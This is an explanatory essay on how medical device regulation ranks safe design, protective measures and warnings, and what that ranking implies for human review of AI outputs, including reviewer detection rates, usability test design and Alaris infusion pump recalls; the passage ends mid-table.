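# Human oversight and design-level controls: how medical device rules rank them and what that means for AI

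## How medical device rules rank ways of reducing risk

Medical device regulation consists of the laws and technical standards that govern products such as syringes, pacemakers, infusion pumps and diagnostic software. Much of it concerns risk management. The manufacturer identifies how a product could hurt someone, estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, and then takes steps to reduce one or both. These steps are called risk control measures, and the rules rank them. Safe design comes first and built-in protection second. Warnings, instructions and training come last because they work only if a person remembers, notices and acts.

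The ranking matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many organizations justify using an AI system by citing human oversight, which means that a person monitors the system, reviews its output or can stop it. A hospital may let software mark suspicious areas on a scan because a radiologist also reads the scan. A company may let an AI agent prepare payments because an employee approves each one. In both cases, safety depends partly on a person's attention, and device regulators have long experience with manufacturers who rely on attention to keep a product safe.

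### The three ranks of ISO 14971

The main standard is ISO 14971, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO confirmed the third edition, *Medical devices* (2019), in March 2025. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

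Jos van Vroonhoven, convener of the group responsible for ISO 14971, sets out the working sequence in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The manufacturer estimates the risk of each hazardous situation and compares it with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer adds control measures and estimates again. If the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all measures, is still too high and nothing more is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, narrow its intended use or give up the project.

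In choosing measures, manufacturers must go through three ranks in order. A mechanical ventilator shows all of them. Suppose a software failure could push air into the patient's airway at too high a pressure. A blower that cannot produce high pressure is inherently safe design, the first rank: the software can fail and the dangerous pressure still never occurs. An over-pressure valve in the ventilator or the breathing hose is a protective measure, the second rank. An instruction to use only the manufacturer's own hose is information for safety, the third rank, and it matters a good deal if the valve sits in that hose. The example comes from ISO/TR 24971:2020, the companion guidance to the standard, which India's standards body reprinted unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023). The same guidance works through four other devices:

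| Device | What can go wrong | Inherently safe design | Protective measure | Information for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use syringe | Someone reuses it on a second patient | Syringe destroys itself after use | Clear sign of first use | Warning against reuse |
| Implantable pacemaker | Battery runs down early | Reliable long-life battery | Alarm before the battery runs out | Typical battery lifetime |
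| Blood analyzer | A wrong result reaches the clinician | Self-calibration | Traceable calibrators supplied with the device | Instruction to check calibration with control samples |
| X-ray equipment | Stray radiation reaches staff | Not feasible | Lead shields and aprons | Radiation levels in the areas staff occupy |

The order is one of preference, as the X-ray row shows. Stray radiation always occurs, so the manufacturer starts at the second rank. Manufacturers can also combine measures from different ranks, and usually do. The guidance justifies the order by the "generally recognised effectiveness" of each kind of measure but gives no figures. Because the order is a generalization, a particular warning could in principle reduce risk more than a particular design change.

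European law contains the same order. Annex I of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), in force since 2017, puts safe design and manufacture first, then protection measures, including alarms where necessary, and then information for safety and, where appropriate, training. Machinery makers follow a near-identical sequence under the standard ISO 12100. Workplace safety agencies teach a longer one, the hierarchy of controls, which runs from eliminating a hazard through substitution and engineering controls down to administrative rules and personal protective equipment. (A lead apron, second rank in the device table, would stand at the bottom of the workplace list.)

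### Why labeling and training come last

*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the clearest account of the reasons for this ranking. It applies the same three ranks to hazards that arise from the way people use a device. The first rank includes connectors that cannot fit the wrong component and the removal of features that users select by mistake. The second includes interlocks, warning screens and low-battery alerts. The third consists of user manuals and training.

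FDA calls labeling and training important but gives three reasons for not preferring them. Users have to remember the information or refer back to it, the labeling may not be at hand when they use the device, and what people learn in training decays over time. All three problems arise because users get the information days or months before the danger occurs. An alarm avoids this delay, which is a fair reason to rank it higher, even though it also needs someone to respond.

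FDA says that labeling and training, the third rank, should also address a hazard unless a design change completely removes the possibility of an error. Any one strategy may be only partly effective, so a single hazard may need several. FDA also says the manufacturer should test whatever measures it chooses to check that they control the hazard and have not created a new one.

Risk controls at every rank can introduce new hazards. The guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted gives examples of doubtful measures, including multiple alarms that confuse the user and so many caution labels that they interfere with operating the device. Design changes that eliminate a use-related risk from the interface can also leave the user less able to step in when something goes wrong. For example, a password on an automatic defibrillator is good security, but a patient could die if the rescuer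 has forgotten it. Anyone who argues for keeping a person in control of an AI system can draw on this part of the guidance, since a design that prevents human mistakes may also prevent a person from stepping in to avert harm.

### The dispute over credit

Ranking warnings last doesn't determine how much they should count toward reducing risk. In Europe, the argument over this lasted most of a decade.

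The law at the time was Directive 93/42/EEC, the predecessor of the MDR. Manufacturers who followed the European version of the standard, EN ISO 14971, could presume that they met the matching parts of the Directive. In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to that arrangement. The 2012 edition kept the standard's requirements but added annexes on how they differed from the law. BSI's *Medical devices* (2012), the British printing, lists seven differences between the standard and the Directive, the last of which concerns information given to users.

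ISO 14971 defines residual risk as the risk that remains after control measures, and it counts information for safety as one of those measures. The last item in the Directive's own list, however, required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks. On this reading, the information comes after risk reduction has finished and cannot add to it, so manufacturers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given". *Risk management for medical devices*, from the certification company LRQA, therefore tells clients not to lower a risk score if the only thing added is a label or a warning in the instructions.

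Another of the seven differences fits poorly with this one. Manufacturers had to apply all three kinds of control, even if the first or second had already made the risk acceptable, unless a further control would not improve safety. So they had to add warnings wherever warnings improved safety, but could not count that improvement as risk reduction.

Notified bodies, the organizations that check devices against European law, objected. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) separates instructions from disclosure of residual risk, which the annexes had not distinguished. Instructions tell the user what to do or avoid so that a hazardous situation does not arise. They may count as a risk control measure, and the manufacturer should document their effect. Disclosure of residual risk tells the user what dangers remain,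 and the manufacturer may not claim that it reduces risk. The paper carried a notice that the Commission had not accepted it. Twelve of the eighteen members of the working group came from manufacturers or their trade associations, which had an interest in counting warnings as risk controls.

The distinction is still sound. Johner Institute's *Risk mitigation through information*, an article by a consultancy that calls the matter a "historical misunderstanding", illustrates it with electricity. Every powered device carries some risk of electric shock, even if it meets every relevant standard. Telling users this helps them decide whether to use the device but doesn't prevent shocks. An instruction to unplug the device before opening the case does prevent them, if the technician follows it.

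The later texts adopt this distinction. In the MDR, information for safety is the third kind of measure, and the duty to inform users of residual risks is in a separate sentence. Van Vroonhoven, who was a member of the 2014 working group, writes that no differences of content remain between the MDR's risk management requirements and the 2019 edition of the standard. The 2020 guidance describes information for safety as a risk control measure, for use only after the manufacturer has found that further reduction by other means is not practicable. It also requires manufacturers to verify that each control measure works, including information for safety, and suggests usability testing as one method. The end of the rule did not make the ranks interchangeable, since BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) still told manufacturers to apply the control options cumulatively.

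The 2012 rule rested only on the position of a sentence in a directive, not on evidence about users, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding that warnings do not work. Its replacement is more useful for thinking about AI. It allows a manufacturer to claim that people will act on the information it gives them, but requires the manufacturer to show that they do.

### Where human oversight of AI belongs

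None of the three ranks is called "human oversight". In June 2026, ISO published ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), separate guidance for devices that use machine learning. The introduction to the final draft, which the Slovenian standards body issued as SIST's *Medical devices* (2026), describes human oversight as critical to the safe application of such devices because they can generate treatment options, select one and carry it out with little or no direct action by a user. That description does not give oversight a rank. The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents.

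The answer depends on what the overseer has to do. "A human is in control" can describe at least three arrangements, and the person's job differs greatly between them.

The weakest measure is for the supplier to tell users that the system can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. The product works the same way whether or not they do. This is information for safety, which ranks third, and all of FDA's reasons apply to it, because users have to remember the advice on the four-hundredth answer as well as the first.

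An alert requires a person to respond when the system detects a condition such as low confidence in its own output or a value outside the normal range. ISO/TR 24971 and the MDR treat alarms as protective measures, and FDA puts warning screens in the same category. The rules therefore already give second rank to some measures that fail if nobody responds. Alerts also cover only the errors that trigger them, which matters for AI because a model that is wrong but reports high confidence may not trigger one.

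The third arrangement is a mandatory review with power to veto. The output has no effect until a person approves it, which is the usual meaning of "human in the loop". The argument for ranking it second is that the software itself holds the output back, much as an interlock keeps a machine from starting while its door is open. A closer match is inspection during manufacturing to detect faulty products, which ISO/TR 24971 gives as an example of a protective measure. A radiologist who checks an AI system's findings before they enter the record does something similar.

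The argument against is that an approval gate guarantees only that someone acts. Telling a right output from a wrong one still depends on the reviewer's attention. An interlock senses whether a door is shut, whereas an approval button senses only a click, so the gate gives no protection if the reviewer approves everything. The comparison with factory inspection also brings an obligation, because under the same guidance manufacturers show that a control in the production process works by qualifying it, for instance by qualifying the inspection method. A company that wants its reviewers to rank with factory inspectors should be ready to show what share of the faults its reviewers find.

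Sources disagree about how to classify even simple measures. The Johner Institute counts a pop-up in a software interface as information, while FDA ranks a warning screen as a protective measure. ISO/TR 24971 puts alarms in the second rank and warnings in the user interface in the third, but a message could be both. FDA puts more readable displays in the first rank, though a person still has to read them. By that logic, an interface that shows the AI's claim next to the evidence for it would be a design improvement.

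The rank of oversight is therefore open to argument, and a supplier can usually find a reasonable reading of the rules that ranks it second. It is more useful to separate protective measures that act by themselves from those that depend on a person noticing a problem. The over-pressure valve is in the first group and the low-battery alarm is in the second. "Design-level controls" here means inherently safe design and the protective measures that act by themselves. All three forms of oversight, including mandatory review, fall outside this category because they depend on a person noticing.

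The ranking also provides an argument against human oversight. FDA's examples of inherently safe design include automating functions that users are prone to get wrong by hand. If people make more mistakes at a task than the machine does, the top-ranked measure may be to automate it, and a rule that keeps people involved could add risk. The argument depends on error rates, which vary by task, so it is strong for adding up doses and weak for a judgment in which the AI system fails in ways nobody has yet counted. If the machine does the task and a person checks it, this removes the errors people made in doing the work but gives them the new task of catching the machine's errors, which they may be good or bad at.

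Failing at that new task would count as a use error, which FDA defines as a user's act or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected, that did or could cause harm, and that device failure alone does not explain. A reviewer who lets a wrong output through fits this definition because the manufacturer expected a correction, and the software's mistake caused harm only because the reviewer did not make one. Where the possible harm is serious, the review is a critical task, and FDA recommends that manufacturers test all critical tasks with representative users before selling the device.

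### What a reviewer is worth in numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how much rests on the reviewer. Call the share of the AI system's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects the detection rate. Then:

residual errors = cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Take 10,000 cases and a system that is wrong in 2% of them.

| Arrangement | Errors the system makes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
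| No reviewer | 200 | 200 |
| Reviewer who catches 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Reviewer who catches 90% | 200 | 20 |
| Design change that halves the error rate, no reviewer | 100 | 100 |
| The same design change, reviewer who catches 50% | 100 | 50 |

Under the formula, a reviewer who catches half the errors reduces risk exactly as much as a design change that halves them, and a reviewer who catches 90% leaves a fifth as many errors as either. Van Vroonhoven similarly calculates the probability of harm by multiplying the probability that a hazardous situation occurs by the probability that it then leads to harm. If a wrong output is the hazardous situation, a better model lowers the first probability and a good reviewer lowers the second. Halving either one halves the probability of harm.

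The case for ranking design first must rest instead on how well manufacturers know the error and detection rates and how stable those rates are. A manufacturer can measure a model's error rate on a large test set, and the same version will perform about as well on similar cases next month. The share of errors that people catch depends on who is checking and under what conditions. It can change with the length of a shift, the number of cases in the queue, or the time since the last error turned up. If a manufacturer knows only that people catch between 50% and 90% of errors, anywhere from 20 to 100 errors could remain. FDA acknowledges that the probability of use errors is very hard to determine and that many come to light only when someone watches people use the device, so it advises manufacturers to decide by the severity of the possible harm.

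Detection rates are also easy to confuse with several figures that are easier to measure. One is the reviewer's overall accuracy. In the example above, a reviewer who approves all 10,000 outputs without reading them is right 98% of the time but detects none of the errors. Another is how well the reviewer does the task alone. A doctor who would find 90% of the abnormalities on a set of scans without help may find a smaller share of those the AI system missed, because the doctor sees the system's answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system misses, despite contrary evidence. Because of it, the person and the machine cannot be treated as two independent checks.

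A third substitute is performance on planted errors, but the result depends on which errors are planted. Suppose that 100 of the system's 200 errors are obvious and the reviewer catches 90 of them, while the other 100 are subtle and the reviewer catches 10. The true detection rate is 50%, and 100 errors remain. A test with only obvious errors would have given a rate of 90%, which implies that only 20 remain. If the developer then improves the model so that all the obvious errors disappear, the system's error rate halves, yet 90 errors still get through, because the reviewer was already catching most of the errors that the improvement removed. The detection rate drops to 10% even though the reviewer has not changed. The rate therefore has to be measured on the system's own errors, in the mix in which they occur, and measured again after each substantial update.

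The formula doesn't account for reviewers overruling correct outputs. If the reviewer who catches half the errors also wrongly overrules 1% of the 9,800 correct answers, that adds 98 new errors to the 100 that remain. The total is then 198, almost as many as the 200 without review. ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to check whether a control measure introduces new risks like this.

Chemical plants and refineries face a similar problem, and they limit how much risk reduction they attribute to a human operator. Their engineers use layer of protection analysis, a method that multiplies together the failure probabilities of the separate safeguards against an accident. By a common convention, they assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by at most about tenfold. This is equivalent to assuming that the operator fails one time in ten, or a detection rate of 90%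 in the terms used above. The figure is a working rule rather than a measurement, and analysts normally apply it only where the alarm is clear, the right response is known in advance and there is enough time to carry it out. Someone who reviews AI output often has none of these advantages. No alarm sounds when the system is wrong, so the reviewer has to find the error among thousands of correct answers and then work out the right answer. Assuming a 90% detection rate for this kind of review is therefore more optimistic than what process engineers usually assume about an operator responding to an alarm.

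## How FDA tests claims about users, and what such tests have found

A device manufacturer that relies on users to prevent harm needs evidence that they will do so. To provide this evidence, FDA recommends human factors validation testing, its version of the summative usability test. Representative users work with the finished product in realistic conditions while observers record what they do. The manufacturer runs the test, and FDA may review the results before allowing the device on the market.

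The procedure comes from FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors. It is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law.

### Choosing the tasks

Well before the test, the manufacturer carries out a use-related risk analysis, which FDA describes in *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft for drugs and drug-device combinations. The manufacturer lists every task involved in using the product. For each task, it lists the errors a user could make, the harm each error could cause, the measures that guard against it, and a method for checking that each measure works. Manufacturers should consider repeated errors as well as single ones, because a mistake that does little damage once may do a lot if the user keeps making it. A reviewer who habitually approves AI output without reading it repeats the same error in this way.

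The analysis identifies the critical tasks. FDA judges tasks by the severity of the possible harm rather than its probability, so a task done once a year is still critical if an error could kill someone. To find these tasks, manufacturers study complaints about earlier models, interview users and run informal prototype tests called formative evaluations.

### In the test room

The validation test uses the final design, including the labels, the manual and the training that customers will get. Participants must resemble the real users, and FDA recommends at least 15 from each distinct group. Nurses and patients count as separate groups, so the recommended minimum for a device used by both is 30 people. The manufacturer's own employees may take part only in rare cases.

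If most customers will receive no training, the test participants receive none. If customers will be trained, some time has to pass between the training and the test, because people forget. An hour's break is sometimes enough, but a gap of a day or more may be appropriate. The test room should reproduce whatever might affect performance, such as dim light, several alarms at once or other tasks.

Nobody helps participants during the session. They have the manual if real users would, but the facilitator doesn't tell them to open it. FDA also rules out "thinking aloud", in which participants describe their thoughts as they work, because people don't normally behave that way. Ruling it out also makes sense in tests of human oversight, because a doctor who has to explain every decision to an observer will probably check an AI system's output more carefully than usual.

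Observers compare each participant's actions with a definition of success that the manufacturer wrote beforehand. They also record close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it in time. Interviews follow, but they can't replace observation because people may make errors without noticing.

Some critical tasks depend on knowledge that behavior doesn't reveal, such as knowing that a device must never be used in an oxygen-rich room. The facilitator tests this knowledge by asking questions. A manufacturer could also use questions to test whether doctors know that an AI system makes mistakes. Observers can test directly whether doctors notice a particular mistake by showing them one.

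### Judging the failures

The test has no numerical pass mark. FDA describes it as "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise", and the analysis focuses on why each failure happened. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores an overheating warning because earlier warnings were false alarms. The suggested remedies include reducing false alarms as well as improving the manual and training.

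Some failures have causes outside the user's control. *Validating the Safe and Effective Use of a Neurorehabilitation System*, a study of a walking aid for stroke patients, reports three use errors and attributes one to a software bug. Other failures are artifacts of the test. For example, a participant may not check an expiration date because nobody expects a test to include expired parts. FDA accepts this kind of explanation, but a long list of artifacts suggests that the test was unrealistic and that the manufacturer may need to repeat it.

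If a manufacturer proposes to address a serious failure with better training or a clearer manual, FDA wants new test data showing that the change works. It rejects promises to fix a known design flaw in the next version.

A manufacturer may accept a serious use error as residual risk only if it can show that further reduction is impossible or impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. FDA gives the example of people who skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood glucose test. They had read the warning and understood the risk of infection, but told the interviewer "that's just not how I do it". Since redesigning the interface probably wouldn't change their behavior, FDA would accept the risk. An AI developer could make a similar argument about reviewers who know they should check the output and don't. The developer would then have to count the errors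 those reviewers let through as residual risk and show that the benefits outweigh the harm those errors cause.

### The two changes of 2026

On May 29, 2026, FDA issued separate guidance on how much of this evidence manufacturers should submit. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, explains its three categories:

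| Category | Typical case | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with no change to the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labeling | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or there is a good reason not to submit test data | The above, plus descriptions of the users and interface, known use problems and a rationale |
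| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and FDA needs test data | A full report with the risk analysis and validation test |

A flowchart determines a device's category. The 2022 draft put every device with new or affected critical tasks in Category 3. The final version adds Decision Point D, where the category depends on whether FDA needs to see test data, given the interface's history, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls. A new single-use blood lancet with a retracting blade has critical tasks but falls into Category 2 because it is simple and similar products have been on the market for years. An implanted infusion pump whose programmer changes from a monochrome screen to a color touchscreen falls into Category 3.

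humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists circumstances that favor submitting a test, including novel technology, recent recalls caused by use errors, and device types with a record of such errors. Many AI products would meet the first of these. The categories govern only what a manufacturer sends to FDA, and it may still need to run the test and keep the results. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, advises companies to be ready to produce them, since in the experience of Lenz and colleagues FDA's reviewers expect to see them.

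On August 3, FDA also revised the 2016 guidance for the first time. It updated the definitions and replaced the sample report outline with a reference to the May document. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that FDA's core expectations for validation testing are unchanged, so the procedure described above still applies.

### What 15 participants can show

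FDA bases its minimum of 15 partly on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, whose results it reprints. Faulkner had 60 people use a software program, then checked how many of the known problems smaller samples would have found. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by only two percentage points.

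These percentages are the share of known problems that at least one person encountered. They do not show how often each problem occurs, and they leave out any problem that none of the 60 people encountered. FDA warns that the chance of encountering a problem varies a great deal between people and situations, so no formula gives the correct sample size for every device.

A manufacturer that wants to claim a low failure rate faces a different calculation. If users fail at a task with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows, with 95% confidence:

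| Independent trials with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if all 15 participants succeed, the true failure rate could therefore be almost one in five. An error that affects one use in 20 has a 46% chance of not appearing among 15 participants. Having each participant do the task 20 times does not produce 300 independent trials, because someone who misunderstands the device will tend to make the same mistake each time.

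FDA's minimum of 15 participants suits the test's purpose, which is to find design faults. If a button is hard to see, several of the 15 will probably miss it, and the manufacturer can move it without knowing whether 20% or 40% of all users would have had trouble. But a test with no failures does not prove that people almost never fail.

The tests are also too short to show how people review AI outputs when errors are rare. Most sessions last about an hour or less, and participants know that someone is watching. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 AI outputs a day and the system is wrong once in 1,000. The reviewer will see about one error every 20 working days, which no short session can reproduce. Practice helps people operate a device, but it may make them less careful when reviewing. *A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting* found that 17 participants completed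 196 of 201 use scenarios and made errors only on their first attempt. A reviewer who has seen no errors for a month, by contrast, may be learning to stop looking.

FDA allows tests in actual use, including as part of clinical studies. It notes that participants in these studies are usually trained differently and supervised more closely than ordinary users, which would tend to make them look more reliable.

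### An auto-injector and an infusion pump

Instructions can work well when the task is short and the user has them in hand. In *Human Factors Usability and Validation Studies of a Glucagon Autoinjector*, Valentine, Newswanger and colleagues (2019) tested a pre-filled injector for emergency treatment of dangerously low blood sugar in people with diabetes. Some of the authors worked for the manufacturer, Xeris Pharmaceuticals.

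The first test compared the new injector with an older kit that requires the user to mix a powder with liquid and draw it into a syringe. Sixteen people each tried to rescue a mannequin twice, once with each device. Fourteen succeeded with the injector and five with the kit. With the kit, people bent the needle, injected the liquid without the drug or left part of the dose behind. The injector removes the mixing step, and the same people did the same task with both devices, so the result gives a rough measure of how much one design change helped.

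The validation test involved 75 participants in five groups of 15, including first responders, caregivers and teenagers. Some received brief training, and others only had time to look at the device and its instructions. All came back a week later to treat a mannequin while a recording played sirens and car horns. They no longer had the full instructions, but the pouch had a short guide printed on it.

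Seventy-four of the 75 gave the full dose. The other, an untrained adult, lifted the injector less than 1.5 seconds after activating it. She had used the guide only to find the injection site and said she would have succeeded if she had read the rest. All 75 followed the instruction to inject into bare skin, which some people in the earlier comparison had not. With one failure in 75, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, but the result is good evidence that a printed guide can support a simple action in an emergency.

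An infusion pump is harder to use, and users did less well in one summative test of such a pump. For *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 experienced nurses in Tianjin, China, fewer than FDA would recommend. After training on the pump, each nurse carried out 12 tasks in a simulated intensive care unit. The researchers recorded 79 difficulties, nine near misses and 36 failures. Many of the failures involved the handle or the mounting clamp. Nurses also failed five times to start the infusion after programming it, failed five times to clear air from the line correctly, and twice entered a wrong number.

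Seven failures involved alarms that nurses did not notice or did not resolve. Two of the 12 tasks told the nurse to deal with an alarm, and together those two produced only one failure of any kind. At least six of the seven alarm failures therefore happened during other tasks, when nurses had no instruction about the alarm. That is a small number from a single study, but it illustrates a risk in testing oversight, because telling people there is a problem to find may remove the hardest part of the job.

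The interviews revealed several causes. Some nurses had not noticed the alarm. One nurse found the volume low and also left an alarm alone because the infusion seemed unaffected. Another did not understand the message "Preset Complete". Wan and colleagues recommended that the pump display the cause of each alarm and the steps to resolve it.

They also asked nurses to look up facts in the manual. Of the ten nurses whose recordings were complete, only five correctly identified the treatments for which the pump must not be used, even with the manual in front of them. Yet the nurses rated the pump 6.3 out of 7 for ease of use and thought they were unlikely to make programming errors. A satisfaction survey alone would have been far more reassuring than the observations.

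### Tests of AI-enabled devices

The same method works for AI products, but what the results mean depends on the tasks chosen. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) reports a test of software that scores each intensive care patient's risk of cardiac arrest from 0 to 100. Twenty-two nurses received 15 minutes of training, waited ten minutes and then performed 18 tasks in about 20 minutes.

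All the nurses could find and read the score. Only 73% correctly identified the severity of an alarm, a task the researchers had classed as critical. The system used flashing yellow and solid yellow for two levels of severity, while the nurses' usual equipment used yellow and cyan. Only 45% managed to set the score limits that trigger an alarm, because the button was hard to see.

The researchers had set a goal of at least 70% success, so results on the critical task met the goal even though about six of the 22 nurses failed it. The researchers expect training and experience to reduce the confusion over colors. Under FDA's guidance, a manufacturer could not rely on that expectation alone, because FDA wants data showing that additional training solves the problem.

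The test examined whether nurses could operate the system and read its output. None of the tasks Oh and colleagues describe presented a nurse with a wrong score, and a nurse who read a misleading score of 12 as "12, low risk" would have passed. The researchers say further studies in hospitals should examine how the score affects clinical decisions.

FDA's requirements for a sepsis predictor leave a similar gap. FDA (2024) authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 items from a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. FDA's order lists "overreliance on the device" and misinterpretation of the results as risks to health. FDA relies on a human factors assessment, labeling and display features to address these risks.

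The order is far more specific about the algorithm than about the clinician. The manufacturer must test the software on representative patients, keep the test data separate from the training data, and report measures such as sensitivity and specificity, including for subgroups. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces FDA's decision summary, describes the main study of 746 patients at three hospital sites. The target was a score above 0.75, and the software scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without sepsis.

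FDA requires evidence that users, in this case clinicians, can "safely and correctly use the device and interpret the results". It does not set a rate at which they must detect wrong scores, or explicitly require a test that includes wrong scores. A doctor who understands that a score means high risk has interpreted it correctly, even if the patient does not have sepsis. The labeling must warn against using the score as the sole basis for a diagnosis, and the display must include the information needed to interpret it. In practice, the screen lists the measurements that raised or lowered the score, which could help a doctor spot an error such as a wrongly entered blood pressure reading. The order doesn't require the manufacturer to measure how often doctors spot such errors. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor how well the software performs, but the order doesn't require it to monitor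 how well clinicians check the software.

The 2026 guidance extends this division between the software and its user to updates. In one example, a manufacturer improves the algorithm of a program that detects lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the interface alone, which puts the change in Category 1. Fiala and Maiorana (2026) offer sample wording for such a submission in their slides for the same FDA briefing. In it, the manufacturer states that the changes do not affect the interface, labeling or training, and that it is therefore submitting no new human factors test data.

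This makes sense if the user's task is only to operate the program. If the user is also supposed to catch the lesions it misses, the update has changed that task. Although the buttons are the same, doctors may no longer catch missed lesions at the old rate, because the remaining misses may be subtler and doctors may trust the improved program more.

### A protocol for "a clinician will catch the system's missed findings"

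A manufacturer could test this claim directly. Suppose a program marks suspicious spots on chest scans, and a radiologist reads every scan. The program misses an important finding in 2% of scans, and the manufacturer's risk analysis assumes that radiologists catch at least 80% of those findings. If that assumption is right, radiologists would reduce the number of missed findings in 10,000 scans from 200 to 40 or fewer.

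The critical task is to find abnormalities that the program has not marked. The use error is to sign off a scan with such an abnormality unreported, and the possible harm is a delayed cancer diagnosis.

The test needs seeded errors, meaning scans with known misses that the manufacturer mixes in among ordinary ones. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* covers some studies that used a similar method, asking users to check settings that contained a deliberate programming mistake. For the chest scans, the manufacturer should use findings that the current version of the program missed and that later scans or biopsies confirmed. Deleting the program's marks from findings it detected would be easier, but those findings are probably more obvious than the ones it missed.

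**Frequency and workload.** The software's misses should appear in 2% of scans, as in normal use. Each radiologist reads 250 scans over five sessions, with the usual pace and interruptions, and so encounters five misses. Participants know that they are testing the software but not how many errors to expect. Nobody asks them to look for its mistakes or gives them feedback between sessions.

**Success criterion and sample size.** The pass mark has to be higher than 80%, because reviewers whose true catch rate is below 80% could reach that figure by luck. With 100 independent misses, a suitable pass mark is 87. Radiologists with a true rate of 80% would have less than a 5% chance of reaching it, while those with a true rate of 90% would have an 88% chance. Catching 14 misses out of 14 would also support a rate above 80%, but radiologists with a true rate of 90% would pass that test only 23%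 of the time.

One radiologist's results on five misses are not independent, because a careful reader will tend to catch more of them than a hurried one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of misses per reader and ρ measures how similar each reader's results are to one another. With five misses each and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the test needs 140 misses and 28 radiologists, and the pass mark becomes about 122. Each radiologist should see a different five misses so that a few easy scans don't decide the result. If emergency doctors will also use the program, they need a separate test.

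The low error rate makes this expensive, and manufacturers will be tempted to raise it:

| Share of scans with a missed finding | Scans per radiologist | Total readings for 28 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | 7,000 |
| 10% | 50 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 10 | 280 |

The test in the bottom row would take each radiologist less than a morning. But they would learn within a few scans that the program is unreliable, and would check it far more carefully than they would at work. A manufacturer might reasonably use a high error rate in early tests to find design faults, but the detection rate it claims should come from the test with a realistic error rate.

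A second group of radiologists should read the same scans without the program. If they find more of the abnormalities the program missed, the lack of a flag is probably making the first group less attentive. The manufacturer should also count the false findings that radiologists add and set a limit on them in advance, because a radiologist who reported a problem on every scan would catch every abnormality the program missed.

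After the last session, an interviewer goes through each spot that both the program and the radiologist missed, to find the cause. A radiologist who never looked at that part of the scan may have been following the program's marks. If so, the program could hide them until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. A radiologist who saw the spot but dismissed it because the program had not marked it may need to see the program's miss rate for spots of that size. As in any validation test, the manufacturer would have to test the revised design again.

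Even this protocol covers only five sessions. To measure attention over months, a hospital could keep adding old scans with known misses to the normal worklist and tell the radiologist that each one was a test after they sign it off. If 28 radiologists each read one such scan a week, the hospital would have 100 results in about four weeks and could repeat the calculation after every software update. Knowing that some scans are tests might keep the radiologists more alert. If so, the test scans would be part of the risk control, and the measured detection rate would hold only while the hospital keeps using them.

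## Infusion pump recalls in which nurses were asked to catch the device's errors

Manufacturers run validation tests before a device goes on sale, but a defect may turn up later, when hospitals may already depend on the device and a repair may take months or years. Under US regulation, a recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it, so a faulty device often stays in use while the manufacturer works on the repair. In several recalls of Alaris infusion pumps, nurses had to catch the pumps' errors until the repair arrived, much as a reviewer has to catch the errors of an AI system.

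### The Alaris SE and its keypad

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid at a rate that a nurse types in. On some Alaris SE pumps, the keypad sometimes registered one press as two, a fault known as key bounce. FDA's *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure* gives the example of a nurse who enters 4 milliliters per hour and gets 44.

Cardinal Health, which owned Alaris, began a recall on August 10, 2006, and wrote to its customers five days later. FDA put the recall in Class I, the most serious kind. The company was still testing a less sensitive keypad, so it sent hospitals a warning label and five steps to follow, which FDA's *Class 1 Recall* (2006) repeats:

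| Interim measure | What staff had to do | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Stand squarely in front of the keypad, ideally with the pump at eye level, and press each key to the proper depth | Prevent some double entries |
| Listening | Count the beeps, one for each digit | Reveal a double entry during typing |
| Screen check | Compare the displayed settings with the prescription | Reveal it before the infusion starts |
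| Independent double check | Ask a second practitioner to check the settings for high-alert drugs | Reveal it before the infusion starts |
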